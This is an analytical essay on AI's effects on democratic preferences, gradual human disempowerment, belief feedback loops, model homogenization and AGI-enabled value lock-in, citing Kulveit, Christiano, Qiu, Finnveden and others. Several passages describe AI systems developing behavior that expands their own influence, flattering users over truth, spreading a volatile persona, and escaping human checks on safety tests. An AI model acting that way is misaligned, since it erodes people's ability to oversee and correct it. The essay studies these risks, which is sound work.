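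The scores also can't show whether the influence was legitimate. The same scores could describe a town that resents a smoking ban for a year and is glad of it afterwards. To distinguish education from manipulation, we need to know how people's minds changed, for example whether they had accurate information and could have refused the influence.

*AI and Epistemic Risk for Democracy* (Wihbey, 2024) describes a similar problem for whole societies. Alignment is meant to fit AI to human values, but if AI has already substantially shaped those values, alignment becomes "AI aligning with itself". A well-designed vote would not help, because it would count opinions that AI had produced. Wihbey wants to preserve an area of "organic" thinking that machines have not substantially shaped.

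Parents, teachers and newspapers have always shaped what people want, so influence alone doesn't make approval worthless. The problem is more serious when a system changes people's preferences and is also scored by those preferences. In that case, approval is better evidence if people still approve after a full explanation of how the system influenced them, or if residents who never used the system come to similar views.

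### Rules that people vote for

Raphael Koster and colleagues at DeepMind tried to avoid choosing a standard on people's behalf. In *Human-Centred Mechanism Design with Democratic AI* (2022), they trained an AI to design a rule for paying out shared money that a majority would vote for. In an online investment game, each participant received some money and decided how much to keep and how much to share for everyone's benefit. The game paid the shared money back under either the AI's rule or a human-designed one. The AI's rule partly made up for unequal starting wealth and penalised people who contributed little, and it won the majority vote.

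A much simpler rule with both features shows how this works. Suppose one player starts with 10 coins and three others start with 2 each. Everyone puts in half, and the pot of 8 grows to 12. If players split the pot in proportion to the coins they put in, the rich player gets 7.5 and the others get 1.5 each. If they split it in proportion to the share of their wealth they put in, everyone gets 3. The second rule also penalises a poorer player who keeps her coins. She gets nothing from the pot and ends with 2, instead of the 4 she would have had by contributing.

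The three poorer players would presumably vote to reward people for the share they contribute. The rich player would then finish with 8 coins, fewer than she started with. She might call this unfair, but it isn't paternalism, because the others would be outvoting her for their own benefit, not hers.

The Koster experiment shows that an AI can find a rule that most players like in a small game with clear rewards. Participants had experienced what they were voting on, so their approval is more informative than a reaction to a description. But the winning rule needed only a majority, and the game did not involve religion, health or ways of life, where people may object to letting a majority decide.

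Suppose that 60% of residents in the bar example now vote for midnight closing. If their reason is the noise, they are not being paternalistic toward the other 40%, but they are if they think drinkers should take better care of themselves. Mill says that neither one person "nor any number of persons" may treat an adult paternalistically, so a larger majority would make no difference. The 60% may commit themselves to an early night, much as the bar owners might agree on a common closing time, but the other 40% have not consented.

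One reply is that people who are outvoted accept elections as a fair way to settle disputes, and so indirectly accept the results. They can also campaign to reverse the decision, which they could not do if an adviser made it and nobody could vote on it. A vote therefore answers part of the complaint against rule by an AI, but people can accept a procedure without agreeing that it may decide everything.

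In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Andy Masley imagines a town that is 80% Catholic and 10% Muslim and votes on everything that gets built. The Muslims want to buy land for a mosque, and the majority will probably refuse. Catholics who vote no to save their neighbours' souls are acting paternalistically, unlike those who just don't want a mosque nearby. Both motives lead to the same refusal, so ruling out paternalism doesn't by itself protect pluralism. Masley would give people with different beliefs control over how they are governed without letting a majority impose one vision of the good life. On this view, an AI that designs popular rules needs limits on which questions it may put to a vote.

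### What people would want if they knew more

The adviser might claim to serve the wishes residents would have if they were better informed. In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI do this for all of humanity. His "coherent extrapolated volition" is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. The AI would act on these wishes only where they agree.

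The best argument for extrapolation is that the alternatives look worse. Programmers who give an AI their own values impose them on everyone else. An AI that serves current opinion protects the mistakes in it, and in a slaveholding society it might have helped to preserve slavery. Extrapolation leaves room for moral progress without requiring anyone to know in advance what that progress will be.

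The standard also comes from the people it governs, at least in theory. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe distinguishes between judging someone mistaken by a standard within her own outlook, which can include her "ideal self", and judging her by a wholly external standard. If residents want a lively town centre, and late opening would drive away the shops and restaurants, midnight closing serves their own goal. People often accept such reasoning in advance. Someone who knows she underrates distant risks might agree to a law that makes her wear a seat belt.

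However, a person who would have agreed to something has not actually agreed to it. Begon cites Daniel Groll's example of a surgeon who fears that an unconscious patient will refuse an operation, and so performs it before the patient wakes up. This is paternalistic even if the patient would have agreed, because the surgeon took away his chance to decide. There is also no direct way to check a prediction about an ideal self, because an idealised person gives no answers to compare it with. Even the "digital twins" that Peng and colleagues tested, which could be compared with people's actual answers, matched them only weakly.

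Pluralists object that ideal judges may still disagree without any of them being mistaken. If all 1,000 residents learned everything there is to know about closing times, they might all want more night buses. But 550 might still favour midnight closing and 450 favour 3 a.m., because some value quiet more and others value nightlife more.

Yudkowsky's requirement of agreement is a partial answer. The AI would provide the buses and leave the closing time alone. That respects the disagreement, but the residents would still need some way to settle the closing time. If the AI instead acted on the view of the 550, it would impose the result of a vote that never took place, and the other 450 would have no chance to campaign or check the count.

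Ideal selves might also agree because of the method used to idealise them. If a model simulates residents learning about injuries first, it could arrive at different preferences than if they first learn about the jobs that late opening creates. The evidence that wording changes people's choices supports this worry, since it suggests that a person may have no single set of "true" preferences to find. Masley criticises the related hope that enough deliberation would end every disagreement about values. He thinks that, taken to the extreme, this hope implies that everyone must eventually be made to agree.

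Carroll and colleagues raise a further problem, which would remain even if someone identified the right preferences. They adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who would hate being one. An assistant that serves his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, even after he had changed and wanted to stop. An AI that serves people's ideal selves could likewise make their actual lives worse.

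Extrapolation is easier to defend as a forecast that people can test than as permission to act. If the adviser predicts that informed residents would choose midnight, the council can give them the information, let both sides respond, and hold another vote. The vote would not show what residents would want under ideal conditions, since they will still be busy and only partly informed. But if they still choose 3 a.m., the council will have learned that the prediction was wrong about the people it governs.

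## How people could lose control without anyone taking it

A town can overrule its AI adviser as long as it can hold another vote, but it might keep voting while its votes decide less and less. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture in small steps, without anyone seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that this could happen even if no AI system seeks power and each one does what its owner asks.

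### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit's group argues that institutions do roughly what people want for two reasons. People control them openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and institutions also need people. A government that lets its workers fall ill loses tax revenue, and a general who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd can't be sure they will obey. The group suspects that being needed protects people more than open control does, and that people underrate this protection because every society has had it.

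The argument assumes that existing institutions, even unfair ones, are limited in how badly they can treat people because they depend on them. If AI could do what people do now, and for less money, an institution could neglect people and still thrive. Open controls such as strikes would weaken too, because a care company would lose little from a strike if it could replace the strikers overnight. The table applies this argument to the city with too few care home places.

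| What the city needs from people | The influence this gives them | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Care staff can strike or refuse | Software and robots |
| Taxes | The council wants residents to prosper | Taxes on a few AI companies |
| Consent | Inspectors and police can refuse unfair orders | Automated enforcement |
| Attention | Ideas spread only if residents repeat them | AI systems that write and share content |

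The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a similar decline in a 2019 essay, *What Failure Looks Like*. Kulveit and colleagues quote his warning that machine learning will improve our ability to "get what we can measure". For example, a city might shorten its official waiting list by using software that discourages people from applying. Christiano also expected some systems to develop behavior that expands their own influence. The 2025 argument by Kulveit and colleagues doesn't depend on this behavior; it requires only that AI be a cheaper substitute for people.

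### Economy, state and culture

In the United States, workers have received about 60% of GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of GDP. Most production therefore serves people who earn their money by working. If AI did the work, the income would go to whoever owned the AI, and firms would have less reason to make what everyone else wants.

Firms have several reasons to replace workers with AI. An AI system works without rest, a firm can copy it for the cost of computing power, and the firm doesn't have to pay it a minimum wage or make social security contributions. The expectation of automation adds pressure too. A care company that expects software to replace its managers in five years may stop training managers, and then it will need the software because it has nobody else to do the work.

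In the milder outcome that Kulveit's group describes, people stay well off but have little influence over what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI-run firms outbid people for land and energy. Pay may be a poor warning sign, because in a simplified model that the group adapted from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

A state that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them. Political scientists see this in rentier states, which live off oil or similar income. The governments of Saudi Arabia and Oman, for example, fund extensive public services but give citizens little say, so people can live comfortably without having control. *Position* (2026), a paper that calls for a tax on AI use, is wrong to claim that most citizens of these two countries live in abject poverty, a claim it also makes about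 Venezuela. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one, which suggests that such income need not destroy established institutions.

States also depend on people to enforce and interpret the law. Police can refuse orders, and fear of revolt restrains even dictators. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both checks. If AI drafted and interpreted laws, citizens might need AI to understand them. Elections could continue while politicians asked AI which laws to pass and what the existing ones mean.

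Culture is the least obvious case. Harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create ideas, pass them on and choose which ones to repeat. Kulveit's group gives an early example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile persona called Sydney. Users shared the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Unrelated models could then imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting, although people had done most of the spreading.

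Human culture could flourish and still lose influence. The group compares this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more expressive than ever but have little power in the states that surround them.

### How one loss speeds up another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the state, the economy and culture can't be relied on to keep each other in check, because influence between them can work against people as easily as for them. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to shape both laws and public attitudes.

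Suppose the care-home city once raised most of its budget from residents but now gets 70% of it from one AI company. When the council proposes to inspect the company's scheduling software, the company threatens to leave. Its AI assistants, which write much of the local news, describe the inspections as a threat to jobs. Residents can still vote, but the company can affect both what they believe and what the council can afford. If the council drops the inspections, the company can automate more of the care homes and gain more money to influence the next decision.

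A remedy in one area can also create a weakness in another. The city might tax the company and pay every resident an income. This would prevent hardship, but it would make residents depend on the council for money, when the council used to depend on them.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the decline begins in culture, because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. It claims that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections and eroded trust, but supports this only with a 2014 book chapter. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) is openly speculative. It describes a scenario in which governments keep rushing to visible emergencies while slower losses go unnoticed, until elected representatives merely ratify what machines recommend.

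Sharma and colleagues suggest how individual reliance on chatbots might contribute to this loss of control. People working with AI could outcompete people working alone, even if the AI-assisted work reflected human values less well. More of a society's work would then be done with AI.

### Why everyone might delegate

Competition can push organisations to delegate decisions even when all of them would rather stop. Suppose two companies run the city's care homes, and each can let either experienced managers or AI decide who receives which care. Delegating saves a company 6 points a year. But a company that delegates also stops training managers, so both companies find it harder to hire anyone who can check or replace the software. This costs 8 points, which the two companies bear equally. If each would otherwise earn 10 points, the payoffs are:

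| | B keeps managers | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps managers | A 10, B 10 | A 6, B 12 |
| A delegates | A 12, B 6 | A 8, B 8 |

If B keeps its managers, A earns 12 by delegating and 10 by not delegating. If B delegates, A earns 8 by delegating and 6 by not delegating. Whatever B does, A earns more by delegating, and the same is true for B. So both delegate and earn 8 each, although they would each earn 10 if neither delegated.

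The payoffs follow a formula from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, about firms that replace workers with AI. In their model, laid-off workers spend less, which hurts every firm in the market. If there are N firms, and each unit of automation saves its owner s but costs all the firms together ℓ, then a firm gains

s − ℓ ÷ N

by automating, while the firms as a group gain only s − ℓ. When s lies between ℓ ÷ N and ℓ, each firm automates and all of them lose.

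In the full model, each further task is harder to automate, so firms may stop partway. In one illustration, AI costs 30% of a worker's wage, workers spend half their income in the sector, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their lost income. Under these assumptions, when very many firms compete, each automates twice as much as would be best for the firms together. The model is about layoffs and spending, so applying it to the loss of managers who can check software extends it beyond its subject, and nobody has measured how large that loss would be.

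Several changes would alter the outcome of the care-home game:

- **The saving.** If delegating saves less than 4 points, neither company does it. If it saves more than 8, both delegate and both are better off. This could be the worst case for residents, because the payoffs count only what the companies gain, and neither company would want to stop.
- **A charge.** Any charge above 2 points for delegating makes it better to keep the managers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend a tax equal to the harm a firm does to others, which would be 4 points here. They find that a universal basic income wouldn't work, because it doesn't change what a firm gains by automating.
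- **The number of companies.** A single owner of both companies would bear the whole loss and keep the managers, but the city would then have one less independent centre of power. With ten companies, each would bear only 0.8 points of the loss it caused, so it would gain 5.2 by delegating.
- **Repetition.** Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that no voluntary agreement would enforce itself, but their firms choose only once. If the companies choose every year, each can promise to keep its managers for as long as the other does. This works if they value next year's earnings at least half as much as this year's. If it takes two years to discover that the other company has delegated, they must value next year at about 71% of this year.

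The city could also put the same requirement in both companies' contracts. Countries have no such authority above them. Kulveit's group warns that if some countries hold back to protect their people's influence, the most powerful economies may end up being the ones where people have the least influence.

### Would aligned AI warn people?

People who see that they are about to lose power usually try to keep it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique published online, argues that AI would help them do so. Only a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the dominant countries. If their assistants were truthful and far more capable than any human, these leaders would learn in advance that their choices were leading to disaster. A group this small could probably agree to stop, especially if its members faced the same choice repeatedly.

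In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, another critic argues that people might not even need to agree with each other to keep control, because self-interest would lead shareholders, directors and officials to vote against any arrangement that their AI told them would end their power. A comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* similarly claims that "corrigible" AI, meaning AI that stays open to human correction, would solve exactly this problem.

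Kulveit and his co-authors have several answers. A trap can be hard to avoid even when everyone knows about it, as in the care-home game, where both companies know the payoffs. If AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, a firm that waits days for its managers to decide may lose to one that doesn't. An institution's AI may also serve the institution rather than the person at its head. Their example is Britain's tax authority, which collects money in the king's name although he has almost no say in how.

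The historical example is weaker than it looks. One critic points out that British kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. Critics also ask why officials wouldn't notice that an AI had stopped serving them and change its goals, a question that remains largely unanswered. Kulveit's side replies that leaders already serve their institutions more than they direct them. That may be true of many leaders, but it doesn't explain why all of them would fail to act on a clear warning.

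*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* itself offers a better answer, in its strongest case for the other side. Truthful AI might be possible but unpopular, because it would have to tell customers that their choices were squandering humanity's future while competing products flattered them. People who profit from delegating might also come to believe that it is harmless, or that AI deserves to inherit the world. A little evidence supports part of this. The users Sharma's group studied tended to approve of conversations that risked distorting their beliefs. The critic found this scenario more convincing than expected but still unlikely, because AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check its answers, and that honesty might carry over to questions they can't check.

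### Who would still hold power

People also have legal rights that don't depend on being useful. If AI systems do all the work but can't own property, the income goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them heavily, and people would still be able to vote. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* therefore expects power to concentrate among a few people rather than pass out of human hands. The paper's rough guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

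*Also very rough response* records a debate in which Kulveit and a co-author reply that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Today, someone who loses her savings can usually still earn a wage, but if nobody could earn wages, one confiscation might leave her with nothing. Owning assets may not preserve influence either. The English landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But as the critics say, this kind of loss moves wealth from some people to others, and it isn't clear why AI systems would end up with the wealth.

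The critics are probably right that concentration of power is the more likely outcome, but the two outcomes differ little for most people. If three shareholders decide how the city ranks applicants for care, humans are in charge, but the residents bound by the decision have lost control of it. The difference matters more for remedies, because a city can tax or sue the shareholders, and it is harder to hold a system accountable when no person directs it.

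*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also asks whether it would be so bad to hand decisions to AI that was wiser and less selfish than people. Anyone who judges decisions only by their results might welcome it. People who willingly gave up the power to decide would not be victims of paternalism, but their children might be if the children could not take that power back.

### What past automation shows

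Earlier machines took over many jobs, and people generally became richer. New kinds of work replaced the old, which helps explain why labour's share of American GDP has stayed so stable. Kulveit's group argues that earlier technologies automated narrow tasks and left the more complex ones to people, as when a calculator does the arithmetic but a person decides what to calculate. AI may be able to do both kinds of task, as well as any new jobs that appear.

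Past data can't settle this claim, because it is about future AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite research finding that displacement has intensified over the past four decades and that new work hasn't always kept pace. The older pattern may therefore be weakening, but this doesn't show that it has ended. Rising incomes wouldn't settle the question of control either, because people can grow richer while having less say.

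The discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* raises a different puzzle. Modern economies already support many people who produce little or nothing, such as pensioners with dementia. If institutions cared only for the people they need, they would presumably have abandoned these people. One reply is that people who work love them and insist on their care. This is reasonable, but it means that affection can protect people who aren't economically useful. Nobody knows how strong that protection would be if everyone produced little or nothing.

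### When it would be too late

People may be able to deal with a gradual loss of control as it appears, because by then they will understand the problem better and have more capable AI to help them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contrasts this with a sudden takeover, where it may be too late to respond once the danger is obvious.

The reply is that people would have to respond through the same governments, markets and media they were losing control of. This is plausible, but Kulveit and colleagues don't say when responding would become impossible, and they list the tipping points among the questions that still need research. This makes their argument hard to refute, because any year in which people still have influence could be an early stage of losing it. A critic in the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* asks for a simple story in which each step is believable and power ends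 up with AI rather than with shareholders or dictators.

Later papers have clarified the question but have not answered it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it. It scores human agency from 0 to 1 but doesn't specify how influence is shared, so a score of 0.5 might describe a world where everyone has some influence or one where half the population has none.

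*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios, including Kulveit's, assume uninterrupted technological progress. A war, a chip shortage or a political backlash could interrupt it. How much an interruption would help depends on what people could still do for themselves. A city could use the pause to take decisions back if it had kept some experienced care managers. Otherwise, it would have to keep running its old software.

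### What anyone can measure now

Kulveit's group suggests tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the share of popular content that people create. Few such figures exist, and most of them measure work.

| Measure | Figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of American GDP | About 60% for over a century | Whether the people being paid still make the decisions |
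| Layoffs in the technology industry in 2025, as reported by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Over 100,000, with AI cited as a main cause in more than half the cases | Whether AI was the real reason, and who decides things now |
| American workers whose jobs include tasks that language models could automate, an estimate cited by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas | Roughly 80% | Whether employers have automated those tasks, and who checks the results if they have |

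*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) tries to measure control more directly, for one person with an AI adviser. Its index is what she could have achieved without the adviser minus what she can expect to achieve while relying on it, both judged by her original goals. If a councillor could have reached 70 points alone and now expects 55, she has lost 15. The index doesn't count changes in her goals, so it would miss an adviser that changed what she wanted but left her fully capable. It is also a theoretical definition, and using it would require estimating how she would have done alone.

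The amount of work people delegate to AI is easier to measure than their control over it, but it is a poor measure of that control. Suppose one AI laboratory lets AI lead 25% of its projects, and its staff can follow, stop and redo each one. Another lets AI lead only 5%, but these include the safety tests, and nobody on the staff can check them. The second laboratory delegates less but has lost more control. Even at the first, only the staff can overrule the AI, not the other people affected by the results.

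To learn how much control its staff have, a laboratory would have to record how often supervisors reject the AI's work, whether they are right to, and how long it takes to undo a mistake. It could also have some teams work without AI for a month each year. If those teams did worse each year, the laboratory would know that its staff were losing the ability to take the work back from the AI, even if supervisors still approved every project.

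## How beliefs and values could become fixed

A laboratory whose staff can still work without AI can change course, but it will do so only if the staff come to think something is wrong. The same is true of a society. Belief lock-in would leave people able to change course but unwilling to, because new evidence would no longer change their minds. Under value lock-in, even people who wanted a change would be unable to make one.

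Suppose the residents of the care-home city come to believe that living far from family does old people no harm. A good study could show them that they are wrong, if they were willing to consider the evidence. But a rule that only medical need counts is a value judgment, which no study could refute, so residents who dislike it need to be able to argue against it and vote it out.

### A belief that feeds on itself

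People learn from language models, which are themselves trained on what people write. The night worker might tell a chatbot her guess that applicants wait about ten months for a care home place. If the developers train the next version on conversations like hers, it may also tell her ten months. She takes this as independent confirmation, although the answer is partly based on her own guess. She then repeats the figure with more confidence, and the developers train a later version on that too.

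*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models this double counting mathematically. One AI and N − 1 people estimate the same unknown number, and each makes a new, slightly inaccurate observation in every round. The people tell the AI their estimates and how confident they are. The AI combines these reports and announces the result, which each person then combines with her own observations.

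Two numbers describe trust. The AI's trust in each person is λ₁, and each person's trust in the AI is λ₂. At 0, the listener ignores the speaker. At 1, she considers the speaker's belief as trustworthy as her own, and above 1 she considers it more trustworthy. The rules for updating confidence are:

person's confidence = confidence from her own observations + λ₂ × AI's confidence

AI's confidence = confidence from its own observations + λ₁ × sum of everyone's confidence.

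If each person starts with confidence c, the AI gains (N − 1) × λ₁ × c from their reports, and each person gets back λ₂ times that. One trip around the loop therefore turns c into

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ × c,

although nobody has observed anything new. When the multiplier (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is below 1, the echo fades, new observations come to dominate, and everyone's estimate approaches the truth. When it is above 1, the echo grows exponentially and new observations can't keep up. The earliest observations then outweigh all later ones, and the group never corrects the errors in them.

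With 100 people and one AI, N is 101 and the multiplier is 100 × λ₁ × λ₂.

| AI's trust in each person (λ₁) | Each person's trust in the AI (λ₂) | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | The group still finds the truth, but becomes overconfident |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 4 | Lock-in |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.2 | The group finds the truth |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Lock-in |

When both trust levels are 0.2, everyone discounts what they hear by 80%, yet the echo still reaches 1,024 times its original strength after five trips. Qiu and colleagues therefore call the condition for lock-in relatively weak.

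The last two rows show that lock-in depends heavily on λ₁. An AI that only averages people's views expresses no more confidence than a typical person, so its trust in each of them is 1 ÷ (N − 1), or 0.01 here. The number of people then cancels out of the formula, and lock-in requires λ₂ to be above 1, which means people would have to trust the AI more than they trust themselves.

Averaging is probably closer to reality when millions of people use a model, because each of them can influence its training only slightly. The researchers concede in a footnote that people give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The conversations that Sharma's group studied suggest that some users trust a chatbot over their own judgement, but nobody has measured either kind of trust for a whole population.

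The model also counts any value other than the exact truth as "false". With 100 people and both trusts at 0.2, the equations give a typical locked-in error of less than a tenth of the error in one person's single observation, because independent errors mostly cancel out. The group would be wrong about the waiting time by a few days and far too sure of its estimate. Two situations outside the model are more worrying. An error that everyone shared at the start would not cancel out, and if waiting times later doubled, people would be too confident in the old figure to notice.

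The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI learns without human help. Both would pull a group back towards the truth, and Qiu and colleagues say it is an open question how they interact with the loop.

### From the equations to real chats

Qiu's group then simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an authority that the simulated people believed was an expert, although the authority got its views from them. After each consultation the simulated people revised their opinions, and another model placed every opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

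On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the scale. In a debate about the legacy of the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, they started in two camps with an average close to 0.5 and ended near 0.9 after 200 rounds.

The equations don't predict this. They have the AI pass on a weighted average, which should leave an evenly divided group near the middle unless one camp is much more confident. The language model may have added a leaning of its own, much as AI representatives sometimes drift towards their model's views when they debate. The researchers also told the agents how far to trust the authority, so the simulation assumes the deference that real people would have to show for the same thing to happen. The researchers never gave the agents new evidence after they converged, so the simulation shows agreement but not lock-in.

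For evidence from real people, the researchers used WildChat, a public collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over about a year. They extracted the concepts people mentioned and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on the same branch. Their main measure of diversity ranges from 0, if all the concepts are identical, to 1, if they are all unrelated. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion.

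| What they compared | Change in diversity |
|---|---|
| Moral, political and religious concepts over time, GPT-4 | Fell |
| The same concepts over time, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Rose |
| All concepts over time, both models | Fell, but rose for GPT-3.5 Turbo after they removed probable automated use |
| Trend before and after three model updates | Turned downward at each update on the main measure |
| Heavy users, after more updates | Fell on all six measures, but only two of the falls were statistically significant |

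The best evidence for the loop is that the trend changed when the model was updated. Slow changes, such as a shift in who uses the website, would be unlikely to alter the trend on the exact day a new model arrived. But a new version also differs from the old one in ability and style, so learning from users may not be the cause. Qiu's group says it isn't certain why the drops occurred, and calls the evidence early-stage.

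The rise among GPT-3.5 Turbo users is hard to reconcile with a general narrowing. People may have found more uses for chatbots or moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but the researchers doubt that this explains the large difference in moral and political concepts.

A more basic problem is that the measure covers what people talk about, which is weak evidence of what they think. If every resident began asking about care homes, measured diversity would fall even if they disagreed as much as ever. It could also stay high while everyone came to agree on every topic.

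### How alike the models are

People who use different models could correct one another, but only if the models differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests with no single right answer and scored how close pairs of answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. For 25 models examined closely, the average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. Two models produced the same nine-word motto for a self-help page, though both came from the Qwen family.

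Much of the similarity in these scores comes from answering the same question. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. The study therefore looked at pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in one of Jiang's tests. The models still repeat themselves two to three times as often as this stricter comparison would predict.

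Schaeffer's group also found that 80.5% of 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models included a river. That share is high, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither group of researchers had a human sample for comparison. Schaeffer's group tried to collect one online but abandoned it because they suspected that most of the answers came from language models.

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) directly compares political arguments written by people and by models. It uses 195 *New York Times* debates, where invited writers had all answered the same question, and puts those questions to five leading models. Of the human writers' main arguments, 65.3% were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4% of the models'. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene but giving up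 the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued something similar, while others wrote about religious ritual or cultural differences.

Newspaper editors presumably invite people who will disagree, so ordinary residents might repeat one another more than these writers did. A model judged whether arguments were substantially the same, but its judgements matched those of human annotators 93% of the time. A gap this large is unlikely to be an artefact.

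Asking models for variety helps. When Kim and colleagues told each model to write a set of essays that differed as much as possible, the share of unique arguments rose to between 45% and 82%. A typical model still found only about half of the arguments people had made. All five models together found 98% of the arguments several writers shared, but only 68% of those a single writer made. In the care-home city, the models would almost certainly mention medical need, but might miss the couple who will only move together.

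### Whether people become more alike

Using similar models can make people's ideas more alike, although people can ignore or rework what a model offers. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT users each had more ideas, but the group's ideas became more alike because the model suggested similar things to everyone. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reports that other experiments found the same pattern in essays and short stories. In one, AI-generated ideas improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. Each writer may therefore have a good reason to use AI even if all of them would prefer a more varied result.

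Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to a chatbot. Among those who used it heavily, nearly 70% more essays took neither side. But participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so people with no strong opinion may have left more of the writing to it.

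The second experiment avoids this problem. Three models revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, using the same expert feedback the students had received. The students' own revisions were small and went in various directions, while the models' revisions were larger and shifted the essays in a common direction, even when the instruction was only to correct the grammar. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, and the edited version added that the country would be ready once the cars could be introduced efficiently.

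There is stronger evidence that people's wording is becoming more alike than that their ideas are. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that the traces an author's native language leaves in research abstracts have become weaker since language models arrived. A study of 880,000 texts found that style had become more uniform while the core content stayed the same. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) examined code submitted to programming contests between 2019 and mid-2026. The code became more alike line by line, but the study found no evidence that the programmers' approaches did. This may not hold for public consultations, which, unlike contests, don't reward people for finding a better approach.

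People can share a belief without being locked into it. Even if every resident made the same argument about care homes this year, a scandal or a new AI model could lead them all to make a different one next year. To detect lock-in, researchers would have to give people strong evidence against a shared belief and see whether AI users changed their minds less than others.

### How a society could fix its values

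The literature on value lock-in concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. The most detailed account, Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2023), argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not claim that such institutions are likely.

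Fixing a set of values in place has three steps. The first is to preserve the values without loss. A written constitution doesn't cover questions its authors never considered, but an AGI could learn their views in detail and apply them to new cases. Keeping several copies of the record of their views would protect it from damage. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being corrupted, independently of the others, the majority of three copies will be wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%.

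The second step is to keep the institution acting on these values. Human officials have aims of their own, whereas AGI systems might be designed to serve only the constitution. The institution could check whether the systems' values had drifted by restarting an unaltered copy of the original system and asking it to judge a difficult case. The philosopher William MacAskill compares this to consulting the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton about the American constitution.

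The third step is to remove the usual causes of political change.

| Cause of change | Example | How AGI might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign rivals | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | A world government, or treaties that AI enforces |
| Death of leaders | Succession changed communist rule in the Soviet Union and China | AI systems don't age, and medicine might stop people ageing |
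| New technology | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread | A dominant power could control new inventions |
| Rebellion | Soldiers join a coup or refuse to stop one | Loyal AI systems replace soldiers and police |

Some rows may matter more than others. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people didn't age, which suggests that death limits tyranny less than it seems to.

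In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that rulers might not need to suppress dissent if they could design a population that agreed with them. Most new minds might be AI systems whose preferences somebody chooses, and people might eventually be able to alter their own convictions. A religious believer, for example, could make herself permanently certain of her faith. Values could then become fixed even without a dictator, because each generation designed the next to share them.

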